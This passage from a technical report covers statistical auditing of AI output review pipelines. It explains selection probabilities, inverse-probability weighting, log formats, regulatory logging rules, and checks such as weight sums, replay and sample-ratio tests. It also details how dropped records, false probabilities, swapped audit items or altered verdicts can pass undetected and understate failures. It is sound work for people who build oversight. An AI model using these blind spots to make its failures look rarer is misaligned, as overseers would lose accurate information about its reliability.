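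The wait applies only to estimates, so if an expert finds a dangerous output on the first day, the company can act on it at once. The company can also use verdicts that arrive after day 14 if it extends the wait for all of that week's transcripts, not just the ones with late verdicts.

### What to keep for passed-over outputs

In the worked example, the pipeline leaves 98,010 transcripts unreviewed. The company needs only a count of these transcripts to estimate missed failures, but it should keep a separate count for each stratum. It should define the strata by detector version, threshold, rule version and audit rate, because each of these could change the probability of review or the meaning of a score.

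Counts of transcripts by score are also useful. The earlier comparison of thresholds relied on knowing that 3,000 transcripts scored between 0.6 and 0.8. With 20 score bands, each 0.05 wide, two detector versions and two rule versions, the company would need to keep only 80 counts a week.

It is better to keep a short record of each passed-over transcript than to keep only counts, which cover only the categories someone chose in advance. If nobody counted passed-over transcripts by language, the company can later only estimate, from the audited ones, how many Portuguese transcripts its audit represents. Inspectors also can't repeat the draws for transcripts that were never recorded. A record with an ID, a score, a language and a few version codes might take 100 bytes, or about 10 megabytes a week for all 98,010 passed-over transcripts.

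The count of the whole frame should be taken before any step that can lose data, for example at the server that runs the model. If a fault prevents 5,000 of 100,000 transcripts from reaching the detector, a count taken at the detector will be 95,000 and nobody will notice the loss.

### When the log itself loses records

Busy logging systems sometimes discard records on purpose. This differs from the selection of outputs for review, because the decision has already happened and an expert may even have given a verdict. The log format of the Decision Service has a separate entry for it, pdrop, the probability that the system dropped the event. The weight of a surviving record is then

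1 / (p · (1 − pdrop))

If the company drops half of its audit records at random, the weight of each remaining record doubles to 200, as it did when the company stored only half of its unflagged transcripts. An analyst who doesn't know the drop probability would estimate about 250 missed failures instead of 500.

Software can get this correction wrong even when the entry is right. Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source machine-learning library that the Decision Service uses, reads pdrop from each log line. An older release sets the record's weight to 1 − pdrop instead of 1/(1 − pdrop). A record that survived with probability 0.1 should count as ten records, but this code would count it as a tenth of one. The error cancels out of a weighted average if every record has the same drop probability, but it matters when the system drops some kinds of event more often than others.

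Unplanned losses are harder to correct because their probability is unknown. *Off-policy Evaluation under Nonignorable Missing Data* proves that estimates of a policy's value remain unbiased when missingness is ignorable but can be biased when it carries information about the outcomes. Suppose a crash destroys half of all records at random, flagged and audited alike. The surviving records represent 50,000 transcripts with 400 failures, so the failure rate of 0.8% is still right on average, but the total number of failures is half what it should be. If the crash instead destroys mainly the records of very long transcripts, and these fail more often, the rate is wrong as well. The paper corrects this bias by weighting each surviving record by the inverse of its probability of surviving. A log can supply that probability directly only if the system dropped the records by a known rule.

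### How existing log formats compare

Recommender and advertising logs already contain many of these fields. The simplest log format is the plain-text one in Vowpal Wabbit's *Logged Contextual Bandit Example*, where "4:1:0.6" means that the system chose action 4 with probability 0.6 and recorded a cost of 1. Together with the context, these values are enough to evaluate another policy. However, the line has no event ID or time, so nobody could match a late reward to it or find out which version of the policy made the choice.

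The library's current log reader uses a fuller record. The table compares that record with those of the Decision Service (as its designers described it), the Criteo release and the Open Bandit Dataset.

| Field | Decision Service | Vowpal Wabbit (current) | Criteo release | Open Bandit Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event ID | key | event_id | example ID | row number |
| Time | time the key first arrives | timestamp | order of IDs only | timestamp |
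| Context | features of the visit and actions | features, with one entry per action | features of every candidate product | user features |
| Action | chosen action | actions | products shown, in order | item and position |
| Probability | yes | probabilities | propensity | propensity score |
| Drop probability | not in the basic record | probability_of_drop | no field; a fixed 10% rule for unclicked ads | no field |
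| Policy version | policy ID | separate model field | one policy throughout | separate files per policy |
| Seed | key and application ID | no separate field | no field | no field |
| Outcome | reward, joined by key | cost | click on the ad and on each product | click |

The two public datasets can leave out some fields because their designers fixed the conditions. Lefortier and colleagues kept one logging policy and one feature encoding for the whole collection period, so a policy version field would have had the same value in every line. A company that changes its detector every few weeks can't leave that field out.

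Vowpal Wabbit's current record has two other entries worth copying. The baseline_actions entry holds the actions of a baseline policy, and a review pipeline could log whether the previous detector would have flagged each transcript. The skip_learn entry excludes an event from training, much as the test marker excludes planted failures from an estimate. In a comment in the older release, a programmer questions whether leaving such events out is "the right logic for counterfactual" estimates. It is safer for a review log to keep these records and mark them, so that each analyst can decide whether to include them.

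Vowpal Wabbit's file format description, *DSJSON*, also requires a version number for the format. Without one, an analyst may misread old records after someone renames a field or changes its meaning. The software also keeps running statistics, including the number of skipped events and unreadable lines and the ID and time of the first and last event (Vowpal Wabbit, *VW::details::dsjson_metrics Class Reference*). These help an operator see whether a file is complete.

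None of the four formats has a field for the reviewer, the rubric or the review status. Clicks don't need an expert to interpret them, so visits don't wait in a queue for review. A company that adapts an advertising log will have to add these fields.

### Whether laws and standards ask for the probability

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically while they operate. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks, monitoring systems after their release and overseeing their use. A company could use selection probabilities to monitor a system after its release, but Article 12 doesn't require them.

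Its most detailed requirements concern remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. Logs for these systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A log that meets only this minimum is like one that keeps only flagged transcripts. An auditor would have no unmatched inputs to sample, and so could not estimate how often the system failed to recognise someone.

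The article does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Many chatbots fall outside both groups, so the company in the worked example might never have to comply.

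ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI system logging, lists a timestamp, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data itself as possible contents of a log entry. VDE's summary of the information the draft requires lists mostly error details and how the system handled them. Neither list includes a selection probability, but the draft doesn't impose a fixed schema, so an operator could add one.

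The draft allows the logging rate to change, which makes the missing probability more important. Its example is a system that logs inputs more often during a cyberattack. Suppose the system normally logs 1 input in 100 but logs all of them during an attack. An analyst who counts entries without knowing the rates would give each input from the attack 100 times too much weight relative to a normal input. The draft calls for documentation that recommends a logging frequency and justifies the criteria for logging an event. If that documentation also gave the rates actually used and the time of every change, an analyst could work out the probabilities from it.

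Under the draft, logging starts when a trigger occurs, such as an unusual input, a software error or a human intervention. If an operator logs only those events, the log has no entries for ordinary outputs. But the draft also lists user requests as a trigger, and an operator that logs every request has a sampling frame, which is a full list of requests from which to select cases for review.

These standards were unfinished in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, had opened for comment on 28 May, so there may still be time to propose adding a field for the selection probability.

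OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions for generative AI. The late-2025 version covered the requested model, the model that replied, settings such as temperature, and the name, score and label of an evaluation, but it had no field for the probability of expert review. OpenTelemetry's sampling threshold, th, gives the probability that the telemetry system kept a trace, which is only one of the stages before expert review. A company could use th for that stage and add its own fields for the flag, the audit and the review.

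### What the log costs

**Storage.** The Criteo release, a realistic example of records with full features, takes up 256 gigabytes for 103 million ad impressions, or about 2.5 kilobytes per impression. Compressed, it takes up 35 gigabytes, or about 340 bytes per impression. At the same size per record, logging decisions on 100,000 transcripts a week would take 13 gigabytes a year, or less than 2 compressed. A service with a billion outputs a day would produce 2.5 terabytes of records daily, and might keep full records only for reviewed outputs and a random sample of the rest.

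Copies of the transcripts take more room. At 30 kilobytes each, 100,000 transcripts a week come to 3 gigabytes. The Decision Service saves space by sending repeated material, such as an article's features, only from time to time and sending references to it in between. Similarly, a review pipeline could store the detector's prompt and policy text once per version. A reference is useless without the original, so the company would have to keep each version for as long as any record refers to it.

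Agarwal and colleagues found that their service took an average of 0.2 milliseconds to choose an article and increased processor use per request on MSN's servers by 4.9%. MSN watched processor use closely because processing power was its main constraint, but it considered the increase acceptable. The 4.9% includes running a model to choose among articles, so logging alone would presumably add less. A review pipeline can also select outputs after the user has received a reply, so the user doesn't have to wait for the selection.

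The joining component also has to hold records while it waits for outcomes. At 1,000 requests a second, a 10-minute wait means 600,000 open records. The company in the worked example would have only about 4,000 selected transcripts open during a 14-day wait, because experts review so few.

**Privacy.** Transcripts can contain medical details, names and passwords, so any second copy must be protected too. Hashing only partly solves this problem. Unless the company uses a secret key in the hash, someone who suspects that a user sent a particular short message can hash that message and look for a match. The ISO/IEC draft asks organizations to identify their privacy and security requirements for logs and to justify any limits that privacy places on logging.

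If a user asks the company to delete a reviewed transcript, the company can often erase the text and anything that identifies the user, but keep the selection probability and verdict. The failure estimate then stays the same, although nobody can test a new detector on that transcript. If the request comes before review, the company should mark the transcript as unread instead of removing it from the count. People who ask for deletion may have had unusually sensitive or troubling conversations, so leaving out their transcripts could bias the estimate.

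**Retention.** As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, companies should store logs long term only if a law or regulator requires it. But a review log becomes more useful as it grows. If every week resembles the one in the worked example, six months of audits would find about 130 missed failures, compared with five in one week, and cut the relative error from 45% to 9%. A year would find about 260 and cut it to 6%.

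A company can delete the sensitive parts of the record sooner and still keep most of this benefit. It might delete transcripts after six months, keep scores, probabilities and verdicts for several years, and keep the weekly counts indefinitely. The company could then run a new detector on only the last six months of transcripts, but it could still compare the recall of its past detectors over several years.

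## False or missing entries and the checks that expose them

A decision record with every field filled in can still contain the wrong probability. Suppose a failure has a true probability p of reaching review, but its record shows q. Experts review it with probability p, and the analyst then gives it a weight of 1/q, so its average contribution to the estimated number of failures is

p · (1/q) = p/q

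instead of 1. If the log shows 0.01 and the true probability was 0.005, as when a company overlooks a storage step that keeps half of its transcripts, each failure counts as half a failure on average, and 500 missed failures appear as 250.

The standard error does not reveal the false entries. In this example, the audit finds about 2.5 failures a week, and the false entries produce an estimate of 250 with a standard error of about 158. The correct entries would give a standard error of about 316, so the false entries also make the result look more precise than it is.

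London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, derive the general formula for recommender logs. For an estimated failure rate it becomes

bias = (1/N) Σ (over all outputs) yᵢ · (pᵢ/qᵢ − 1)

Only failures contribute to this sum, so false probabilities on sound outputs don't bias it. An entry that is too low can inflate a failure's contribution without limit, while one that is too high can at most remove it. If the log showed 0.001 for audits that ran with probability 0.01, the company would estimate 5,000 missed failures.

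An error of a given size matters most when the true probability is small. Recording 0.505 instead of 0.5 lowers the item's contribution by 1%, but recording 0.015 instead of 0.01 lowers it by a third. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) also warn about this in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, and call verifying propensities one of the most critical steps in their work.

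A correct entry can also become false later. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Meta generally keeps complete records of ad impressions only for a recent period, and a 1% random sample of older ones. An analyst who combined old and recent impressions without correcting for the sampling would undercount the old ones by a factor of about 100.

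Some analysts raise small probabilities on purpose. Li and colleagues describe replacing every selection probability below a chosen floor with the floor, which limits the largest weights but adds some bias. With a floor of 0.01, a failure audited with probability 0.002 would get a fifth of its correct weight. In *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Saco (2026) recommends applying the floor before the random draw instead. The system then selects with the higher probability, and the log can show the number it used.

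### When the route and the probability are both missing

In the worked example, experts found 305 failures in 1,990 reviews. If the log doesn't record how each transcript reached review or with what probability, these totals are consistent with very different overall failure rates.

| How the 1,990 reviews might have arisen | Estimated failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged (300 failures) and 990 audited (5 failures) | 800 | 0.8% |
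| 1,500 flagged (300 failures) and 490 audited (5 failures) | 1,305 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 flagged (200 failures) and 990 audited (105 failures) | 10,700 | 10.7% |
| All 1,990 drawn at random from the 100,000 | 15,327 | 15.3% |
| All 1,990 flagged, with no audit | 305 to 98,315 | 0.3% to 98.3% |

The verdicts don't show which row is right. Losing one of the two fields does less damage. The analyst can still estimate the failure rate if only the routes are missing. If only the probabilities are missing, the analyst may be able to work out the audit rate from the number of transcripts in each group.

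### Faults injected into a news site's log

Agarwal and colleagues measured how several logging faults affected the Decision Service, including the altered browsing histories and early clicks described in the previous section. They used 80% of one day's MSN data for training and 20% for testing. They introduced one fault at a time into the training records and trained a policy on them. They then estimated the policy's click rate twice, once from the faulty training records and once from the intact test records. The table shows the factor by which the two estimates differed.

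| Fault in the training records | Gap | Counterpart in a review pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | within 5% | |
| Other articles replaced the algorithm's choice in 10% of records, as when editors override it | 3.0× | A triage lead swaps items in the queue, and the new items inherit the old ones' probabilities |
| A new feature marked the chosen article | 8.7× | A new detector learns from a field that shows whether a transcript went to review |
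| User demographics were missing | 2.4× | A database fault removes the language field that a detector relies on |
| Clicks on two popular articles arrived early | 1.3× | Experts confirm failures faster than they clear sound transcripts |
| Default values replaced 20% of browsing histories | 1.2× | Users edit conversations between scoring and review |

The gap of 8.7 probably arose because the policy learned to pick whichever article carried the mark, so it matched the log on nearly every visit. An ordinary policy matches only some visits, and dividing by p compensates for the visits it misses. If a policy matches every visit, its weights average the number of available articles instead of 1, which raises its estimated click rate. The policy would lose this advantage on a live page, where no article carries the mark.

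The override has the clearest counterpart in oversight. Suppose a triage lead replaces 99 of the 990 audited transcripts with 99 unflagged ones that look suspicious. If 5% of the substitutes are failures, they add about five failures, each with a weight of 100 because the log gives it the replaced transcript's selection probability of 0.01. The estimate of missed failures rises from 500 to about 945. The lead may have been trying to help, and experts did find more failures, but nobody knows how likely the lead was to pick a given transcript. The company can let the lead add transcripts to the queue, as long as the log marks them as selected by a separate route and the audited ones stay in.

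Agarwal and colleagues had encountered the overrides, the leaked decision and both feature faults in practice. But their experiment can't rank the faults by severity, because they chose how many records to alter for each one, such as 10% for one fault and 20% for another. The experiment also covers only one day on one site, and the published gaps have no error ranges.

The gaps were also measured on policies that an algorithm learned from faulty data. Counting failures with fixed weights involves no learning, so swapped items would still distort the count, but a leaked decision would not change it. A company also could not rely on the same comparison to find faults in its own data. The researchers kept the test records intact, but on a live site editors would override choices in the test records too, so the two estimates might agree and both be wrong.

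### Adding up the weights

If the probabilities are right, the weights of the reviewed outputs add up, on average, to the size of the frame. The probability cancels as before, so each output adds 1 on average, whether or not it is a failure. In the worked example, the sum is 1,000 × 1 + 990 × 100 = 100,000. If half the audits are missing, the sum falls to 1,000 + 495 × 100 = 50,500.

Some variation is normal. If each transcript has a separate draw, the standard deviation is about 31 for the number of audits, and so about 3,130 for the sum. The table shows how several faults would affect the sum and the estimated number of failures.

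| Fault | Sum of weights | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 800 |
| Half of the audit records vanish at random | 50,500 | 550 |
| All records of flagged transcripts vanish | 99,000 | 500 |
| A triage lead swaps a tenth of the audits | 100,000 | about 1,245 |
| The records of the five audited failures vanish | 99,500 | 300 |

Only the loss of half the audits is obvious from the total, which falls almost 16 standard deviations below its expected value. Losing every flagged transcript lowers the total by just a third of a standard deviation, because each of those records has a weight of 1. Summing the weights separately for each stratum exposes that loss, since the flagged group adds up to 0 instead of 1,000.

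Separate sums don't help when the entries for audited failures are missing, because the sums count reviews regardless of their verdicts. This could happen if the review tool crashed whenever an expert marked an unflagged transcript as a failure. The audit group would add up to 98,500 instead of 99,000, which is within normal weekly variation, and the company would conclude that its detector catches every failure.

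The sum of the weights can reveal that some transcripts had no chance of being selected. If only transcripts that cross a threshold are reviewed, the weights add up to 1,000 in a frame of 100,000, so the log represents only 1% of the transcripts. If the audit can never select 10,000 very long transcripts, the sum averages 90,000 instead of 100,000. The company can notice either problem only if it counts the frame without relying on the weights.

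London and Joachims use the same check for recommender logs. For any policy, the average of its probability for each logged action divided by the logged propensity should be 1. They also show that wrong entries can pass. In their example, three actions have logged probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. For a policy that chooses uniformly at random, the average weight is

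(0.05/0.1 + 0.15/0.1 + 0.8/0.8) / 3 = 1

Errors can cancel in the same way in a review log. Suppose half of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts are in English, and the log records an audit probability of 0.01 for each transcript. If the true probability is 0.015 for English and 0.005 for other languages, the weights still add up to 99,000 on average. But if 400 of the 500 missed failures are in other languages, the estimated number of missed failures averages only 400 × 0.5 + 100 × 1.5 = 350. Adding up the weights separately for each group would reveal the error, because the sums would average 74,250 for English and 24,750 for other languages instead of 49,500 each.

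For a recommender, the equivalent of separate sums is to test, for each action, a policy that always picks that action. London and Joachims prove that this detects a common fault, in which a later filter blocks some of the recommender's choices in some contexts but the log keeps the original probabilities. The average weight falls below 1 for blocked actions and rises above 1 for the rest. In simulations, this was more sensitive than testing a uniformly random policy, but it raised more false alarms as the number of actions grew. A company that checks dozens of strata every week should expect some false alarms too.

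### When the check passes or fails for the wrong reason

The weights will always sum to the correct total if someone calculated the probabilities from the log's own counts. Suppose reviewers skip 100 of the 990 audited transcripts, and an engineer then records a probability of 890/99,000 for each of the other 890. The weights still sum to exactly 99,000, whatever made the reviewers skip those 100.

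*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that propensities estimated this way pass both the average-weight check and the tests that Li and colleagues proposed. In the paper's simulation, one item appeals to 70% of all users, and a niche item appeals only to one group, which the recommender can identify but the log doesn't record. Suppose the group contains half of all users and the recommender shows the niche item to 90% of its members and 10% of everyone else. Then 90% of the people who see the niche item like it, so the estimate favours it over the item with 70% appeal, although only half of all users would like it if everyone saw it.

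A correct log can also fail the check. Lefortier and colleagues computed the average weight, which should be 1, for the Criteo data using policies that ranged from the one that had produced the log to a uniformly random one. For the uniformly random policy, the average was 0.982 on banners with one product, 0.373 with five and 0.506 with six. The 99% interval for five products was about 0.26 to 0.49.

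Lefortier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to high variance. Some banners had tiny probabilities and very large weights, so a sample usually contains too few of them and the average comes out too low. A review log would have the same problem if 10,000 transcripts each week were audited at a rate of 1 in 100,000. In about nine weeks out of ten, the audit would select none of them, and their weights would total 0 instead of 10,000. In the other weeks, the total would usually be 100,000. The researchers limited their benchmark to banners with one product. Even for those, the interval of 0.970 to 0.994 just excludes 1.

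Their data also show that the check reveals little about losses related to the outcome. On one-product banners the true click rate was 0.54%, but an analyst who didn't know that the release omits 90% of unclicked impressions would calculate 5.1%. The published figures imply that the average weight for the random policy would hardly change, falling from 0.982 to about 0.978. The researchers could correct for the loss because they had set its rate themselves. If a fault in a review tool removed acceptable transcripts more often than failures, nobody would know the rate needed to correct for it.

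### Comparing logged probabilities with what the system chose

Li and colleagues worked on a search engine's spelling corrector, which selected rewritten queries to try. It randomly decided whether to try each alternative to the top suggestion, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers used two tests to check the logged probabilities.

The arithmetic-mean test compares how often the system chose an action with the sum of the probabilities logged for it. In the worked example, the probabilities for the 99,000 unflagged transcripts add up to 990, so there should be about 990 audits. The harmonic-mean test gives every chosen item a value of 1/p and every other item a value of 1/(1 − p). The average should be 2, because

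p · 1/p + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 2

Each of the 990 audited transcripts has a value of 100, and each of the 98,010 passed-over ones has a value of about 1.01. The total is 198,000, or an average of 2 per transcript. With only 495 audits, the average would be about 1.5. An analyst has to leave out the flagged transcripts because their p is 1, which makes 1/(1 − p) undefined.

If every transcript has the same logged probability, both tests and the sum of weights depend only on the number of audits, so running all three is redundant. When audit rates vary, the three checks can give different results. Suppose the company audits 90,000 lower-risk transcripts at 0.2% and 9,000 higher-risk ones at 9%, which again gives 990 reviews on average.

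| Fault | Reviews (990 expected) | Sum of weights (99,000 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| The lower rate is really 0.1% | 900, or 3.0 standard deviations low | 54,000, or 6.7 low |
| The higher rate is really 8% | 900, or 3.0 standard deviations low | 98,000, or 0.15 low |

The sum of weights is much better for finding errors in small probabilities, which distort the estimate most, but it's almost useless for finding errors in large ones. The harmonic-mean test behaves similarly when all the probabilities are small. It also requires a probability for each passed-over output, which is another reason to keep short records of them. London and Joachims consider this a disadvantage because many recommender logs contain only the chosen actions' probabilities. Lefortier and colleagues couldn't run either test because the available products differed from one impression to the next.

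Saco suggests grouping records by their logged probability and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its records that the system selected. This would show which of the two audit rates was wrong. But none of these comparisons would reveal the triage lead's swaps, which leave the number of reviews in each group unchanged. Saco warns that the comparison can reveal severe errors but "cannot certify correct logging". Li and colleagues also say that their tests detect only some problems. The tests helped them fix faults in early versions of their data collection and showed no major problems in the final log of about 15 million result pages.

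### Sample ratio mismatch

Companies that run A/B tests look for similar problems by counting users. If an experiment should assign half of its users to each version but the log contains clearly more users of one, something has gone wrong, and engineers call this a sample ratio mismatch. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's A/B tests have one. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025), on experiments at LinkedIn, calls the mismatch one of the most important signs of poor data quality.

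A mismatch can reverse a result. When MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, users engaged with it so much more that a filter misclassified some of them as bots and removed them from the analysis. This left too few users in the log for the 16-card version, and engagement appeared to fall. After the team corrected the fault, the larger display had higher engagement.

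Microsoft compares the counts with a chi-square test and withholds an experiment's results if the p-value is below 0.0005. In the audit of 99,000 unflagged transcripts, that threshold would trigger an alert if the number of reviews differed from 990 by more than about 109. If a fault removed a tenth of all audits, the test would usually miss it in a single week's count, but not in the combined count for four weeks. *Running HighQuality Experiments at Scale* (2022) describes monitoring the counts continuously with a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks.

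Counts are more informative when combined with a comparison of the groups' characteristics. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) tested the ratio on each of an experiment's nine days and also compared the two groups on eight characteristics that the experiment could not have affected. A company can likewise compare audited transcripts with the other unflagged ones by score, length and language. Suppose 10% of unflagged transcripts are very long and the review tool loses all of them. The remaining 891 audits would not trigger Microsoft's alert, but it would be practically impossible for none of them to be very long by chance.

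But if the tool loses only the five failures, 985 audits remain, and their average length and score hardly change. The company can compare only characteristics it knows for every transcript, and it knows the verdict only for the reviewed ones. A/B tests have a related weakness, because a filter that removes the same share of engaged users from both versions doesn't change the ratio of users between them.

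### Replaying the draws and matching the records

Li and colleagues also describe checking individual records by replaying each draw from its logged seed, an idea they credit to Bottou and others. Agarwal and colleagues used replay to find several faults in the Decision Service. In some cases, finding the first point where the replayed run differed from the original was enough to reveal the fault, for example that the system had dropped data.

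In the worked example, a replay lists the transcripts that the audit should have selected. The triage lead's 99 substitutes have verdicts but are not on the list, and the 99 transcripts they replaced are on the list but have no verdicts. Replay can also show that a logged rate is false. If the log gives an audit rate of 1% but the pipeline used 0.5%, about 495 transcripts with draws between 0.005 and 0.01 are on the list but never reached review.

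A list of transcript IDs can reveal losses too small to show up in a total. If the records of the five audited failures are lost, five of the 990 transcripts on the list will have no verdict. The company can send those five to experts again and recover the estimate of 800, if it kept the transcripts and took the list from outside the review tool. It should do this even if only a few verdicts are missing, because each failure among them adds 100 to the estimate.

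Transcripts that never entered the frame have no ID to replay, so the company still needs a separate count at the server that runs the model. Replay also can't detect a verdict that someone changed from "failure" to "sound", because the draw still gives the same result, the transcript still has a verdict, and the weights still add up. To find changed verdicts, the company would have to keep the original entries or have a second expert reread a random sample of the transcripts marked as sound.

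## Whether a missing probability can be recovered

A company with missing or false probabilities in its log may be able to recompute them from other fields or estimate them from patterns in the data. It can also try to estimate failures without the probabilities by predicting the verdicts that experts never gave. These methods depend on different assumptions, and none works in every case.

### Recomputing from stored settings

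A missing probability can be recomputed exactly, without rerunning the detector, if the log still has the threshold, the version of the selection rule, and the score from the detector run that decided each transcript's route.

Suppose the scores and flags are missing, so the company reruns the detector to find out which reviewed transcripts it had flagged. Experts had reviewed 300 failures because the detector flagged them, but the rerun doesn't flag 10 of these. An analyst mistakes these 10 for audited transcripts and gives each a weight of 100 instead of 1. The estimate rises by 10 × 99 = 990, from 800 failures to 1,790.

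Ten changes in 300 is a rate of 3.3%, and some of the language-model judges described earlier changed their verdicts more often than that between identical runs. Changes in the other direction can't offset this, because only the five audited failures could gain a flag, each lowering the estimate by 99, while 300 failures could lose one and raise it. Even a rerun that dropped 1% of the flags would add an average of 297 failures to the estimate.

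Schultzberg and Ottens suggest comparing reconstructed results with the originals using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. If the rerun flagged 990 of the original 1,000 transcripts and no others, the index would be 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, but the estimate would still more than double if the ten missing transcripts were failures. The sum of the weights would rise by only 990, about a third of its usual standard deviation.

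The company can repair most of this damage if it still has the random draws or can repeat them from the seed. Suppose flags and the audit were the only routes to review. A reviewed transcript with a draw of 0.01 or higher can't have come from the audit, so the detector must have flagged it and its weight is 1. This identifies about 99% of flagged transcripts.

The company can also ignore the flags and count only reviewed transcripts with draws below 0.01, each with a weight of 100. On average these include 3 of the 300 flagged failures and 5 of the 500 unflagged ones, so the estimate still averages 800. Its standard error rises from about 222 to 281, because most of the known failures no longer count.

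### When training software recomputes probabilities

Developers of language models have had a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference engine and adjust the model's parameters with separate software, the trainer. The engine picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acts as the logging policy, and the probability with which it picked a token is the propensity. The trainer can use the probability the engine recorded or recompute it.

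The two values often differ even when both programs load the same parameters. Computers round the result of each calculation, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and the two programs add them in different orders. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token for vLLM, a widely used engine. For small differences, this corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 4% in a token's probability. If the differences were independent across tokens, they would typically change the probability of a 1,000-token answer by a factor of about 3.5.

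*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with an engine called VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems in three ways.

| Engine and source of the probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where recorded and recomputed values are equal | stayed around 0.93 |
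| vLLM, recomputed by the trainer | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost 0 after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, recorded by the engine | fell to about 0.4 |

With recomputed probabilities, a standard measure of the distance between the old and new models stayed close to its value in the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The measure used the same recomputed values, so it couldn't show that they were wrong.

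Recording the engine's probabilities didn't prevent the decline either, because the trainer also uses its own calculations to update the parameters. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update. A failure estimate only divides by the inclusion probability, so an accurate record of that probability is enough.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Reweighting.** The trainer can multiply each token's influence by its own probability divided by the engine's. This is unbiased, but a few tokens get enormous weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the upper bound on the error was more than twenty times as high with the exact correction as with none. They cap the ratio instead, with a lower cap for tokens the model was confident about. Their method needs the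 engine's raw probability from the moment of sampling.
- **Finer rounding.** Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched both programs from the BF16 number format to FP16, which is eight times as precise. The mismatch over whole answers became about 24 times smaller. On 1,460 problems within the model's ability, ordinary training with BF16 peaked at 73% or 84% accuracy, depending on the software, and then collapsed. With FP16 it reached 99%.
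- **Replaying recorded choices.** Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones they use. Developers can record the engine's choices and make the trainer repeat them. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found this necessary when the trainer made many updates from one batch of answers.

In the VeXact experiments, capping large ratios and discarding answers with too much total mismatch gave results close to those with no mismatch. But the researchers needed VeXact to find out which settings worked.

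Old parameters can cause more trouble than rounding. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small model for 40 steps. It reached 46.5% accuracy when the engine and trainer matched closely. Without correction, it reached 26.4% with a low-precision engine and 0.2% with an engine that kept its original parameters while the trainer's changed. The best correction raised the 0.2% to 32.0%. A review company would likewise expect larger errors from running this year's detector on last year's transcripts than from rerunning the old version.

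They also warn that an engine can record the wrong probability. Some engines exclude unlikely tokens before picking one. If the excluded tokens had a total probability of 0.1, a token listed at 0.45 was picked with probability 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The engine has to report the probabilities it used for the draw, just as a review pipeline has to record the audit rate it applied rather than the one in a settings file.

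### Estimating the probability from recorded features

If the rule itself is lost, an analyst can estimate how often it selected items with given features. Strehl and colleagues, who used each ad's frequency on a page in this way, divided each reward by the estimated probability π̂ or by a floor τ, whichever was larger:

V̂(h) = (1/N) Σ 1{h(x) = a} · r / max(π̂(a|x), τ)

When every relevant probability is at least τ, the average error is provably no larger than the typical error in the estimated probabilities π̂, divided by τ. For example, if τ is 0.01 and an estimated audit probability is off by 0.001, a failure's weight can be wrong by up to 10%.

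A higher floor tightens this limit but also lowers the estimate. When Strehl and colleagues raised τ from 0.01 to 0.05, the estimated click rate of a policy that chose ads at random fell from 1.54% to 1.11%. They consider underestimates safe because an underestimate won't lead a company to launch a bad ad policy. In oversight, an underestimate is the dangerous error because it makes the AI system look more reliable than it is.

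The method treats a rule that changes over time as if it were random. Suppose a company audited unflagged transcripts at 2% in the first half of the week and not at all in the second. Using the average probability, 0.01, gives the right answer if failures were equally common in both halves. But if 400 of the 500 missed failures came in the second half, the audit would find about 2 of the other 100, and dividing by 0.01 would give an estimate of 200.

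The rule also can't depend on the data the analyst uses for the estimate. A supervisor who raises the audit rate whenever recent verdicts look bad would violate this condition. Strehl and colleagues conclude that, in general, no estimator can handle rules that respond to both the current item and past results when the probabilities are unknown.

### Why an estimate can be more precise than the true probability

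Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003) proved in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* that weighting by a flexible estimate of the propensity can be more precise than weighting by its true value. The estimate's errors follow chance variation in the sample, so they help cancel it.

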